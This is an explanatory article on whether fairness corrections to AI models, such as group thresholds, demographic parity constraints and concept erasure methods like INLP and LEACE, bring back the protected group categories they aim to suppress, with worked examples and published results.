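# Do Group-Aware Corrections to AI Outputs Reintroduce the Categories They Suppress?

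## What would it mean for a correction to bring back the category it suppresses?

A group-aware correction is a change to an AI model, or to its outputs, that uses a group characteristic such as race or gender to make the model depend less on that characteristic. Developers make such changes because a model trained on human records and writing learns their patterns, including unwanted ones. A program that ranks job applications may prefer men for engineering posts, and a language model may continue a sentence about a nurse with "she". To correct this, developers have to name the category, sort people or texts by it, and build the result into the procedure. This raises the question of whether the category has gone or has only moved to another part of the system. The answer depends on what "bringing back" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

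### Groups, proxies and representations

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not depend. Wang, Yin and colleagues give race, gender and age as typical examples in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). They add that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, religion, national origin or sex.

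A protected attribute left out of the data can still be inferred from proxies, which are permitted features correlated with it. A home address, for example, can partly reveal race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) analyses clinical notes in which some sentences state a patient's race outright, while others mention only that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter or had recently immigrated from France.

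The attribute is harder to identify inside a neural network, the kind of model behind current language and image systems. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. Each layer's list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Usually no single number in it stands for gender. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes concepts as features spread across many units, with the units of one feature overlapping those of another, which is one reason it is hard to remove a single concept and leave the rest alone.

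### Four senses of "reintroduce"

1. The correction takes the group as an input. Either somebody used group labels to build it, or the running system has to know the group of each person it handles. Establishing this needs no experiment, only a reading of the procedure.
2. The group is recoverable from the corrected outputs or representations. That is, some specified kind of probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, predicts the group better than chance. The kind of probe is part of the claim.
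3. A stereotyped association, meaning a learned link between a group and a trait or role, still affects outputs. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives a formal test: change only the group named in a prompt, and the probabilities of the possible outputs should stay about the same. *StereoTales* (2026) describes a looser one, in which a model receives one attribute of a character, writes a short story, and the researchers count which other attributes it attaches, out of 19 such as age, gender and religion.
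4. The category gains social force. People who run the system, or whom it judges, come to treat the group as more important than they did before. Evidence for this has to come from people and institutions. Wang and colleagues mention the risk of reinforcing discrimination as one reason why developers often lack complete demographic data.

A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case where representation of race fell while stereotyping rose. The study compared versions of the language model Llama 3 before and after alignment, the extra training that makes a model's answers acceptable. In ambiguous prompts, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" more as colours and less as races, but it linked "black" with guilt and weapons more often.

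### Why representing a group is not stereotyping it

A model can contain information about gender without being biased, as *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) shows with two sentence openings. After "The king laughed because", a competent model should give "he" a high probability, since maleness is part of what "king" means. After "The salesperson laughed because", nothing in the sentence supports "he", and a strong preference for it reflects a stereotype. A model with all gender information removed would do badly on the first opening and could not identify the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

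Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, arguing that the right answer sometimes requires treating groups differently. A US shop that bans headwear may refuse an interviewee's baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. Recognising a stereotype also requires knowledge of it. A filter for sexist jokes is of little use if it does not encode the fact that people associate women with shopping. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reviewed in the paper, 32 were based on the premise that groups should be treated the same.

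The same authors found that models often miss differences that matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that models are unaware of these differences. It suggests that they may recognize a difference but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. Results improved across four benchmarks and ten models when the models were asked to identify the relevant difference before making a decision. This is consistent with the models already having the information, although the first question may also have given them a hint.

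A model's internal mechanisms may not follow this distinction, even though it is clear in principle. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) identified the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions of gender and set the top 50 to zero. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, and the probability shifted to neutral words such as "person" rather than to the opposite gender. But on prompts where gender was part of a word's meaning, as with "woman" and "she", the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. A benchmark with only the stereotyped prompts would have shown the reduction in stereotyping but missed this second drop.

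To measure the association on its own, *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the people in a scene fixed and varies the ending. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable with the phone. The paper compares the model's internal activity when the answer is "grandfather" with its activity when the answer is "grandson". A component that responds equally to both answers probably encodes the people in the scene, and it drops out of the comparison.

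### Ten points between two groups

Suppose a model scores job applicants, and group A averages 60 points while group B averages 50. The developer subtracts 5 points from every score in group A and adds 5 to every score in group B. Both groups now average 55.

The correction step now requires each person's membership in group A or B, so a group-blind rule, which does not receive the protected attribute when it decides, could not carry it out. Information about the group also remains in every earlier layer, where a probe can read exactly what it could before, because the correction changes only the final number.

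Whether group membership can still be inferred from the output depends on more than the groups' averages. The example below uses bell-shaped scores, two groups of equal size and a pass mark of 65. Spread here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average.

| Case | A passes | B passes | Best guess of group from score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction, spread 10 in both | 31% | 7% | 69% right |
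| After correction, spread 10 in both | 16% | 16% | 50% right |
| After correction, spread 5 in A and 15 in B | 2% | 25% | 74% right |

If the spreads are equal, the two distributions are identical and the score carries no information about the group. The correction then also achieves demographic parity, meaning that predictions are statistically independent of the group. If the spreads are unequal, the score still carries information about the group, so the correction does not achieve demographic parity. An observer who guesses "A" for every score within 8 points of 55 and "B" otherwise is right about three-quarters of the time.

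When scores are not bell-shaped, groups can have equal averages and equal spreads and still differ, so their whole distributions have to match. Equal group averages are a condition for defeating linear probes. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) aim for the much stronger condition that the groups' distributions be indistinguishable.

The arithmetic also doesn't show why the groups differed. Let B be women, and suppose the gap arose because the model takes 20 points off for a women's college on the CV, which half of them list. Without that deduction, they would average 60, like the men. After the correction, the men average 55, the women who list the college average 45, and the other women average 65. The group averages match, but the stereotyped association still lowers the same women's scores by 20 points each. The scores can't show social force either, because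 that depends on whether applicants and staff who hear of the adjustment begin to see one another more as members of A and B.

### How a probe reads a group

To train a probe, a researcher runs inputs with known labels through a trained model and stores each input's representation at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from these representations and scores it on inputs held out from training. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret a score such as 87.8 by itself. If 80% of applicants are men, for example, a probe can score 80% by always answering "man".

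One remedy is to train the same probe on scrambled labels, which shows how well it can score when there is no real pattern to find. Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained probes to tell stereotyped answers from factual ones. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes averaged 0.845 on a measure where chance is about 0.5, while probes trained on scrambled labels scored between 0.494 and 0.498. Hu and colleagues used the final layer's representation to predict which of four racial groups a statement concerned. They were right about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Such scores establish that a probe can extract the information, but, as Belinkov stresses, they don't show whether the model uses it.

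A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use curved boundaries and interactions between the numbers. The two give different results for the applicants with unequal spreads. Because both groups average 55, a linear probe fitted in the ordinary way finds no tendency for higher scores to go with either group and gives everybody the same estimate. A nonlinear probe can learn that scores near 55 suggest A and reach 74% accuracy.

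This matters for concept erasure, which changes a representation so that a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from it. Linear guardedness means that no linear probe does better than a constant guess, but a nonlinear probe can still predict the group when this condition holds. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) add in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that earlier nonlinear methods are stronger in practice but leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone or "merely harder to recover".

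Disagreement can also arise because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Belinkov cites experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which nonlinear probes did well on real labels and nearly as well on random ones. A high score from a powerful probe may therefore reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than the information in the model.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, deal with this by charging for effort. Imagine that Alice and Bob both hold the representations of 1,000 applicants, but only Alice knows who belongs to which of two groups. Sending Bob the labels with no help costs one bit each, 1,000 in all. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the cost per label drops to $-\log_2 0.9$, about 0.15 bits, or 152 bits in total. Bob needs the probe as well, however, so its cost joins the bill:

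$$\text{description length} = \text{cost of the probe} - \sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the representation of applicant $i$ and $y_i$ the label. Minimum description length (MDL) probing reports this total. It has two standard versions, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still sets out in much the same form. The variational version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take fewer bits. The online version never sends the weights. Alice sends a tiny first batch of labels, both sides train a probe on it, Alice uses that probe to compress the next, larger batch, and so on. If the pattern is strong, a few examples reveal it and the later batches take few bits.

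Voita and Titov tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. At its lowest layer, a probe predicted real parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and tags randomly assigned to words with 96.3%. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that ELMo encoded the random tags better than the parts of speech. Variational code length, which is shorter when labels are easier to extract, ranked them correctly, at 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones. Accuracy can also be misleading for a protected attribute. Probes could identify gender 80% of the time in each of two corrected models, but need only a handful of examples and a tiny probe for the first, and a large probe and a great deal of data for the second. Gender would be recoverable from both models but much easier to extract from the first.

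### Where a correction can act

Developers can intervene at five points, and these differ in when the procedure needs to know the group.

- In the data, they can add, drop or reweight examples, so that female engineers, say, appear as often as male ones. They need group labels while preparing the data and not afterwards.
- During training, they can penalise the model when its predictions differ by group, or fine-tune it on answers they prefer. Here too the labels matter only while the model is being built.
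- In the representation, they can erase the attribute or steer, which means adding, removing or replacing a direction in the model's internal activations while it runs. Saillenfest and Lemberger need group labels to fit their projection, and then apply the same projection to everyone. The system of Simai and colleagues erases without receiving the group, but to steer it takes the desired group as an input.
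- At the decision threshold, they can set a separate pass mark for each group. Marks of 70 for A and 60 for B would select exactly the same applicants as the five-point shifts with a common mark of 65. The procedure needs the group of every applicant, every time.
- In an instruction, they can tell a language model in words not to assume that a nurse is a woman. Nobody has to label any person, but the category and often the stereotype itself now stand in the model's input.

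## Can a decision rule treat groups equally without using the group?

The obvious way to stop a decision from depending on a characteristic is to withhold it. For example, a developer can delete the gender column and train a group-blind model on the rest. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness. It appeals partly because of the ideal of a society in which race does not matter. But Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that race-blind policies may not bring about such a society where people have long been treated differently because of their race.

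### Why leaving the group out is not enough

Proxies in the remaining data can still reveal what a deleted group column contained. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding. Its main example is online advertising, where months of browsing can reveal a person's sex or sexual orientation even if no single visit does. It also cites an informal study that used the stated preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden it. A lender that relies on such proxies can avoid a group deliberately or, despite good intentions, by accident.

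Ignoring group membership also leads to mistakes when nobody wants to discriminate, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from finance gets the majority's most talented students and the minority's less talented ones. Even if the employer hires both groups at the same rate, it still misses the minority's most talented students.

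In place of blindness, Dwork and colleagues proposed that a rule should treat similar people similarly. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities with which the rule gives person $x$ each possible outcome, and let $d(x,y)$ be a number for how different $x$ and $y$ are with respect to the task. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can simply be the difference between the two chances of a yes. If scores run from 0 to 100 and distance is the gap in score divided by 100, two applicants who are 10 points apart may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of acceptance. An ordinary pass mark breaks this condition, since applicants just above and just below it get opposite results. Rules that satisfy it are usually lotteries with different odds for different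 people.

"Awareness" in the paper's title means awareness of this distance. Later writers use the word more narrowly, for rules that receive the protected attribute. The two meanings are connected because deciding which minority engineer resembles which majority financier requires knowledge of both groups. Dwork and colleagues expected human experts to supply some of that knowledge, and they admit that obtaining the distance is the hardest part of their proposal. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that the right distance will often not be a simple function of the features the learning system receives, and that a finite sample of people cannot guarantee the condition for everyone.

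Treating similar people similarly does not by itself give groups equal results. Suppose two groups are the same size, with scores spread evenly from 50 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 100 in group B, and a lottery gives each applicant a percentage chance of acceptance equal to their score. Anyone who scores 80 has an 80% chance, whatever their group, yet the lottery accepts 75% of A and 50% of B. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap such a rule can produce equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average shift in one group's scores that would reproduce the other's. Here that distance is 25 points. Similar treatment therefore guarantees roughly equal acceptance rates only when the groups' scores are already close.

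A rule can also select groups at equal rates and still be unfair. A firm could interview as many minority candidates as majority ones, deliberately choose unqualified people from the minority, and later cite their failure as a reason to stop. Demographic parity permits this, which is one reason Dwork and colleagues reject it as a complete definition of fairness. They still give methods for imposing parity when a society wants preferential treatment.

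### The most accurate fair rule when the group is known

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, extend earlier results to show that a developer who wants parity loses the least accuracy by setting a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a model gives each applicant a probability of success, using the group along with everything else. With no constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone above 50%. If this accepts too few people from group B, the developer can accept more of B, reject more of A, or both. Accepting a B applicant at 49% barely lowers expected accuracy, while accepting one at 20% lowers it a lot. The developer should therefore accept the best rejected applicants in B first, and reject the weakest accepted ones in A first, until the acceptance rates match, which gives each group its own threshold.

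The same form is also optimal if the developer only wants B's acceptance rate to reach, say, 80% of A's, or if the number of places is fixed. Within each group, a stronger applicant never loses out to a weaker one. But accuracy here means agreement with the labels in the data. If past recruiters undervalued B's applicants, the labels reflect their judgment, and part of the apparent loss of accuracy from parity is only disagreement with those recruiters.

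Other models predict a quantity, such as a salary, instead of a yes or no. For these, Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, restate a formula from earlier work for the most accurate prediction that satisfies parity, with error measured by its square:

$$f^*(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(\eta(x,s))\big)$$

Here $\eta(x,s)$ is the ordinary best prediction for a person with features $x$ in group $s$. The function $F_s$ converts it into a rank, the share of group $s$ with a prediction no higher than this one. The function $Q_{s'}$ gives the prediction at that rank in group $s'$, and $p_{s'}$ is that group's share of the population. The formula averages the predictions that people of the same rank get in each group.

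In the example above, A's scores run from 50 to 100, so a member of A who scores 80 stands 60% of the way up the group. A member of B at the same rank scores 60. Because the groups are the same size, both people receive the average, 70. After the procedure is applied to everyone, both groups' scores run evenly from 25 to 100, so their whole distributions match, not only their averages. Mathematicians call this averaged distribution a barycenter, a centre of mass for distributions.

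The formula keeps the order within each group, because a higher prediction always gives a higher rank and therefore a higher result. Like the five-point shifts, it is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group. A pass mark of 70 on the new scores is the same as pass marks of 80 for A and 60 for B on the old ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a philosophy behind affirmative action that would justify matching ranks. If one group has had less access to resources, its strongest members may resemble the other group's strongest members more than their raw scores suggest.

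### Training with the group and deciding without it

The law may forbid a decision rule from using an applicant's group, or the group may not have been recorded. Developers have therefore tried using group labels only during training, so that the model's decisions are roughly equal across groups even though it doesn't use the labels to make them. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes and criticise them on three grounds.

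They prove first, in their Theorem 4, that such a rule can never be more accurate than group thresholds that accept the same share of each group. Suppose both rules accept 30% of A and 30% of B. The thresholds take the 30% with the highest probabilities of success in each group. If the blind rule accepts anyone else, it has to leave out somebody from the same group with a higher probability. Let $\pi$ be the share of all applicants whom the thresholds accept and the blind rule rejects. Then

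$$\text{accuracy lost} = 2\pi\,(\bar p_{\text{out}} - \bar p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ is the average probability of success among the people left out and $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ the average among those who replace them. If the blind rule exchanges 5% of applicants, and the averages are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 3 percentage points. The loss is zero only if the two rules choose the same people.

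A group-blind rule and a group-aware rule can choose the same people if the permitted features completely determine the group. Suppose that every application carries the title "Mr" or "Ms". Any rule that uses both title and gender can then be rewritten to use the title alone. If $x$ is the permitted features and $z = g(x)$ is the group, then $f(x,z)$ equals $f(x,g(x))$, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn the second form during training. This model is formally group-blind, but it makes exactly the same decisions as a model with a threshold for each gender. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be just as legally suspect. They also note that developers have an incentive to add features that predict the group but are irrelevant to the job, because doing so can improve a blind rule's results.

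Usually the features reveal the group only in part, and the blind rule then helps some of the wrong people. The paper shows this with 2,000 simulated job applicants, half of them women. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5. Women also had longer hair. Past employers had looked only at experience, with a 50% chance of hiring at just over 10 years and nearly 99% at 12. The paper trained a method by Zafar and colleagues on 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

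The trained rule had no access to gender, so it favoured long hair as a proxy for being female. This almost equalised the hiring rates, with women's rate at 105% of men's. Women with long hair gained, as did several long-haired men whose experience would not have got them hired. Several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, who were among the best qualified, lost jobs that past employers would have given them.

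Hair length is a deliberately contrived feature, but the researchers found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and research interests, were only weakly related to gender. A model trained to predict gender from them rated a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even so, the blind rule changed 43 admissions to rejections, and 5 of those applicants were women whose other features looked typical of men.

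On these data, the ratio of women's admission rate to men's was 71.4% without any correction. The blind method raised it to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%. The paper repeats the comparison on five public datasets. For predicting high incomes, the blind method left women's rate at 29% of men's, while thresholds raised it to 52.9% with equal accuracy. For predicting which customers would respond to a bank's marketing, both methods achieved parity between married and unmarried people. Part of the difference arises because the particular blind method used only approximates the parity constraint. The theorem establishes which kind of rule is better, but not the size of the advantage.

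### The group estimate inside the best blind rule

These experiments leave open whether a cleverer blind rule could avoid guessing at the group. Divol and Gaucher prove that, for two groups and under mild conditions, the most accurate one cannot. The best group-blind prediction that satisfies parity depends on a person's features only through two numbers. One is the ordinary prediction, $\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among people with features $x$. The other is a signed estimate of group membership:

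$$\Delta(x) \propto \frac{P(S=1 \mid X=x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(S=2 \mid X=x)}{p_2}$$

Each term divides the probability that a person with these features belongs to a group by that group's share of the population. $\Delta$ is positive if the features are more typical of group 1, negative if they are more typical of group 2, and zero if they are equally typical of both. With two groups of equal size, an 80% probability of group 1 gives $0.8/0.5 - 0.2/0.5 = 1.2$. If group 1 made up 80% of the population, the same probability would give zero, because knowing the features would not have changed it.

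Two people with identical ordinary predictions can therefore receive different fair predictions, solely because one has features more typical of a group. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, derive a formula that shows how much each person moves. The solution pairs cases that look like group 1 with cases that look like group 2, and gives both members of a pair the same prediction. Under exact parity, this prediction is

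$$\frac{|\Delta_2|\,\eta_1 + |\Delta_1|\,\eta_2}{|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2|}$$

Suppose the first applicant has an ordinary prediction of 70 and is 87.5% likely to belong to A, which makes $\Delta$ equal to 1.5. The second has an ordinary prediction of 50 and is 62.5% likely to belong to B, which makes $\Delta$ equal to −0.5. If the solution pairs them, both receive 55, so the first drops 15 points and the second rises 5. Predictions change most for people whose features strongly suggest a group, because changing theirs closes more of the gap for the same loss of accuracy. People with a $\Delta$ of zero keep their ordinary prediction.

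The first applicant's actual group makes no difference, so a member of B with the same features also loses 15 points. The short-haired woman faced the same problem, and here even the best possible rule causes it. This can happen even if the developer never programmed an estimate of group membership and no part of the model is labeled as one. A rule that ignored $\Delta$ would either violate parity or give up accuracy.

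Accepting a less accurate rule is not a good way around the problem either. Divol and Gaucher show that every group-blind rule that satisfies parity disturbs the order within groups, unless the ordinary predictions already satisfied parity. They assume that the features never reveal a person's group with certainty. Suppose a rule did keep the order in both groups. Within each group, the ordinary predictions could then be recovered from the fair ones. The conversion would be the same in both groups, because any set of features can occur in either group, and its ordinary and fair predictions don't depend on the group. Parity gives the fair predictions the same distribution in both groups, so converting them back would give the ordinary predictions the same distribution too. The ordinary predictions would then have satisfied parity already. The result counts ties as a disturbance, so it also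 covers a rule that gives everybody the same prediction, which reverses nobody's position but erases the order.

Accept-or-reject decisions have a similar solution, which Divol and Gaucher take from earlier work. The rule accepts a person if the ordinary prediction exceeds a pass mark that depends on the person's estimated group probabilities. Divol and Gaucher construct cases in which the best blind rule rejects a candidate, but accepts the same candidate when the employer raises the standard and accepts fewer people overall.

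### Why a guessed group does not give parity

Developers commonly guess each person's group and apply the group-aware formula to the guess. Generali Lince and colleagues show with small examples that this generally fails to produce parity between the real groups. The method seems simpler than the best blind rule, which also depends on an estimate of the group.

One of their examples uses the two groups above, where A's scores run from 50 to 100 and B's from 0 to 100. If the score is the only feature, everyone below 50 must belong to B. Above 50, members of A outnumber members of B by two to one, so the best guess is always A. The formula therefore treats the top half of B as members of A and gives them scores that are too low. Somebody in B with a score of 80 gets 70 instead of 85. With correct labels, half of each group would reach 62.5. With guessed labels, half of A still does, but only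 a quarter of B.

Making predictions independent of the guessed group also fails to make them independent of the real group. In a second example, predictions have the same distribution in the two guessed groups, but 40% of one real group and 60% of the other fall in the lower half of the range. A guess discards the uncertainty in the estimate, so it treats a person who is 51% likely to belong to A the same as one who is 99% likely to, whereas $\Delta$ differs between them.

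Other tests of the shortcut used records of 20,649 American law students and crime figures for 1,994 American communities, with white and non-white as the groups. The shortcut left a gap between the groups that the method based on $\eta$ and $\Delta$ could close. On the community data, it also gave a worse balance of accuracy and parity than an earlier blind method. A noisy group label can still be useful if the developer treats it as one more feature and recomputes $\Delta$ with it. The more reliable the label, the closer the solution comes to the group-aware formula.

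A developer who settles for partial parity must also choose whose predictions to change. If the penalty measures how far apart the groups' predictions are, everyone's prediction moves part of the way toward the other group's. If it counts only how many people's predictions fail to match the other group's, some pairs of people from different groups end up with identical predictions, while the rest, often those at the extremes, keep their original ones. Generali Lince and colleagues compare the first approach to an egalitarian view of fairness and the second to the view that equality for most people is enough.

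### What a fair model reveals about its training data

Parity has a useful consequence for privacy. If a model accepts both groups at the same rate, its decision about one person gives an observer no information about that person's group, as Dwork and colleagues prove. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, give an exact formula for what remains when parity is imperfect. An attacker who sees only the decision can achieve at most

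$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{gap in acceptance rates})$$

where balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates in the two groups. Suppose that a model passes 31% of A and 7% of B. An attacker who guesses "A" for everyone who passes and "B" for everyone else is right about 31% of A and 93% of B, an average of 62%. If both groups pass at the same rate, the best possible average is 50%, as good as tossing a coin. An attacker who sees the score behind the decision may do better, unless the scores themselves are independent of the group.

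The experiments tested this on data about income, reoffending, medical care and faces. Before any correction, an attacker who saw a model's scores could infer race with a balanced accuracy of 60% to 62%, and sex with 57% to 79%. Training for parity brought the attacks down to about 50%, but one of the two training methods reduced the models' own accuracy by 15% on the income data and 5% on the medical data. Requiring equal error rates instead of parity did not stop the attack, because it lets acceptance rates differ between groups whose true outcomes differ.

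Parity for a group does not protect every smaller group inside it. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who must reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everybody else. The advertiser could meet this requirement even if most of the HIV-positive people who saw the advertisement had AIDS. Knowing that someone saw it would then reveal little about whether they are HIV-positive but a good deal about whether they have AIDS.

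Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, found a different kind of leak. Their attacker wants to recover the group of every person in a model's training data, and already knows each person's other attributes, their true outcome and the model's decision about them. The attacker trains a classifier on a separate set of similar people whose groups are known, and uses it to guess the group of each person in the training data, with a confidence level for each guess. A second program then changes some of these guesses so that the model looks fair with respect to the guessed groups, while keeping the total confidence of the guesses it changes as low as possible.

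Suppose, for example, that a model hires 20 of 100 people and is known to hire men and women at equal rates. The attacker first guesses that 50 are men, of whom 15 were hired, and 50 are women, of whom 5 were hired. These guesses give unequal hiring rates of 30% and 10%, so probably some of the hired "men" are women, or some of the rejected "women" are men. Changing the five least certain hired "men" to women brings the rates to 22% and 18%. The attacker can detect this pattern of errors by knowing that the rates are equal, without learning anything from any single decision.

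Ferry and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on each of three American datasets. The table shows the share of people whose group the attacker identified correctly when the target model satisfied parity.

| Data | Group to infer | First guess | After using parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1994 census | Gender | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Public health insurance, Texas 2018 | Age (youngest quarter or older) | 86.0% | 87.5% |
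| Income, Texas 2018 | Race (white or other) | 71.5% | 76.4% |

An attacker whose first guess did not use the model's decisions was less accurate at guessing race to begin with but gained more, going from 69.0% to 75.6%. Stricter parity led to larger gains. Concealing the constraint helped little, since the attacker could work out which kind of fairness the model satisfied by measuring its behaviour on the separate set. On the 1994 data, this attacker still identified 85.6% of people correctly.

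The models in the table used a separate threshold for each group, which can reveal the group more directly. If the pass mark is 70 for A and 60 for B, an applicant known to have passed with 65 must belong to B. Thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because attackers also gained up to 6 points against a training method whose finished rule does not receive the group. The equality of two rates is a single fact about tens of thousands of people, so it could hardly correct thousands of labels unless the attacker's first guesses were skewed in a consistent direction. They may well have been, since the attack models were trained with extra weight on the smaller group. An attacker with better-calibrated guesses would probably gain less.

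The two results are compatible because the attackers have different information. Parity protects against somebody who sees only the output, such as a manager who receives a list of accepted names with the details removed, but it doesn't guarantee protection against somebody who also has the application forms. Aalmoes and colleagues dismiss the attack by Ferry and colleagues as unrealistic because developers would not disclose how they trained a model. But the attacker needs to know only that the rates are equal, which can be estimated and is sometimes public because a regulator asks for it. Anyone can infer from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", for instance, roughly how far a compliant employer's selection rates can differ.

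## What does erasing a group attribute from a representation leave behind?

Concept erasure is attractive because changing a representation once could remove the need to correct each output separately. If a model's representation of a CV contained no information about gender, no score or ranking produced from that representation alone could depend on gender. But it is hard to establish that no information remains. Each erasure method removes the patterns that a particular kind of probe can use, and since 2016 stronger probes have repeatedly found gender in representations that had passed an earlier test.

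### Removing one gender direction

The early targets were word embeddings, which represent each word by a few hundred numbers and place words used in similar contexts close together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, subtracted the numbers for "she" from those for "he", did the same with other such pairs, and took the main direction these differences share as the gender direction $g$. From every word $w$ that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then removed the part that lies along $g$:

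$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

Here $g$ has length one and $w \cdot g$ measures how far the word leans towards "he" or "she". They also moved words so that each neutral word was equally far from both members of a gendered pair. Somebody has to decide which words count as neutral, because words like "grandmother" should keep their gender.

Erasure sets each word's value along $g$ to zero, so a test that measures bias along $g$ finds none. But gender may also show up elsewhere in the representation. Suppose each word has only two numbers, its value along $g$ and a second that is high for caring and clerical work. "Nurse" is (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.7), "engineer" is (0.5, −0.6) and "captain" is (0.4, −0.7). Erasure sets every first number to zero, but the second number still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "engineer" and "captain".

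In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) gave the first clear demonstration that this happens in real embeddings. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the correction and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and had a standard algorithm sort their corrected embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, against 99.9% before the correction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words was right on 88.9% of 4,000 others, down from 98.3%. With a second correction method, which trains the embedding to concentrate gender information in one number that users can drop, the clusters matched slightly less often (85.6%) but the classifier was right more often (96.5%). After correction, "nurse" was no longer close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist",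 "caregiver" and "teacher".

The label in these tests is whether a word leaned toward "he" or "she" before the erasure, not any person's gender. The classifier therefore mostly recovered the stereotyped association, so recoverability and stereotyping are hard to tell apart here. They are easier to tell apart in representations of people.

### Removing directions until a linear probe fails

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use data to find the directions to remove. They train a linear probe to predict the group and treat its weights as a direction. They then remove that direction from every representation, which makes the probe give the same answer for everyone. A new probe trained on what is left can often still predict the group, so they remove its direction too, and repeat until no new probe does better than guessing. They call this method iterative nullspace projection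 (INLP). A probe's nullspace is the set of directions that have no effect on its output.

The experiment used GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, with 7,500 words that leaned male, 7,500 that leaned female and 7,500 neutral ones. Before erasure, a linear probe perfectly separated male-leaning from female-leaning words. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%. Gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions, which explains why removing one or a few had achieved so little.

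Then they trained a small neural network on the same embeddings after erasure, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They had expected something like this, since INLP is meant to stop only linear probes. But to anyone who had run only the first test, the fall in the linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3% would have looked like complete success.

### What it takes to defeat linear probes

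Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean representation. Equivalently, no component of the representation has any covariance with the group labels.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that the penalties for training probes are convex, so the average penalty on a set of predictions is at least as large as the penalty on their average. A linear probe's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, the probe therefore does no better than a constant guess equal to its prediction for that mean. In the other direction, if two means differ, a probe can reduce its penalty by starting from the constant guess and tilting its predictions slightly along the difference.

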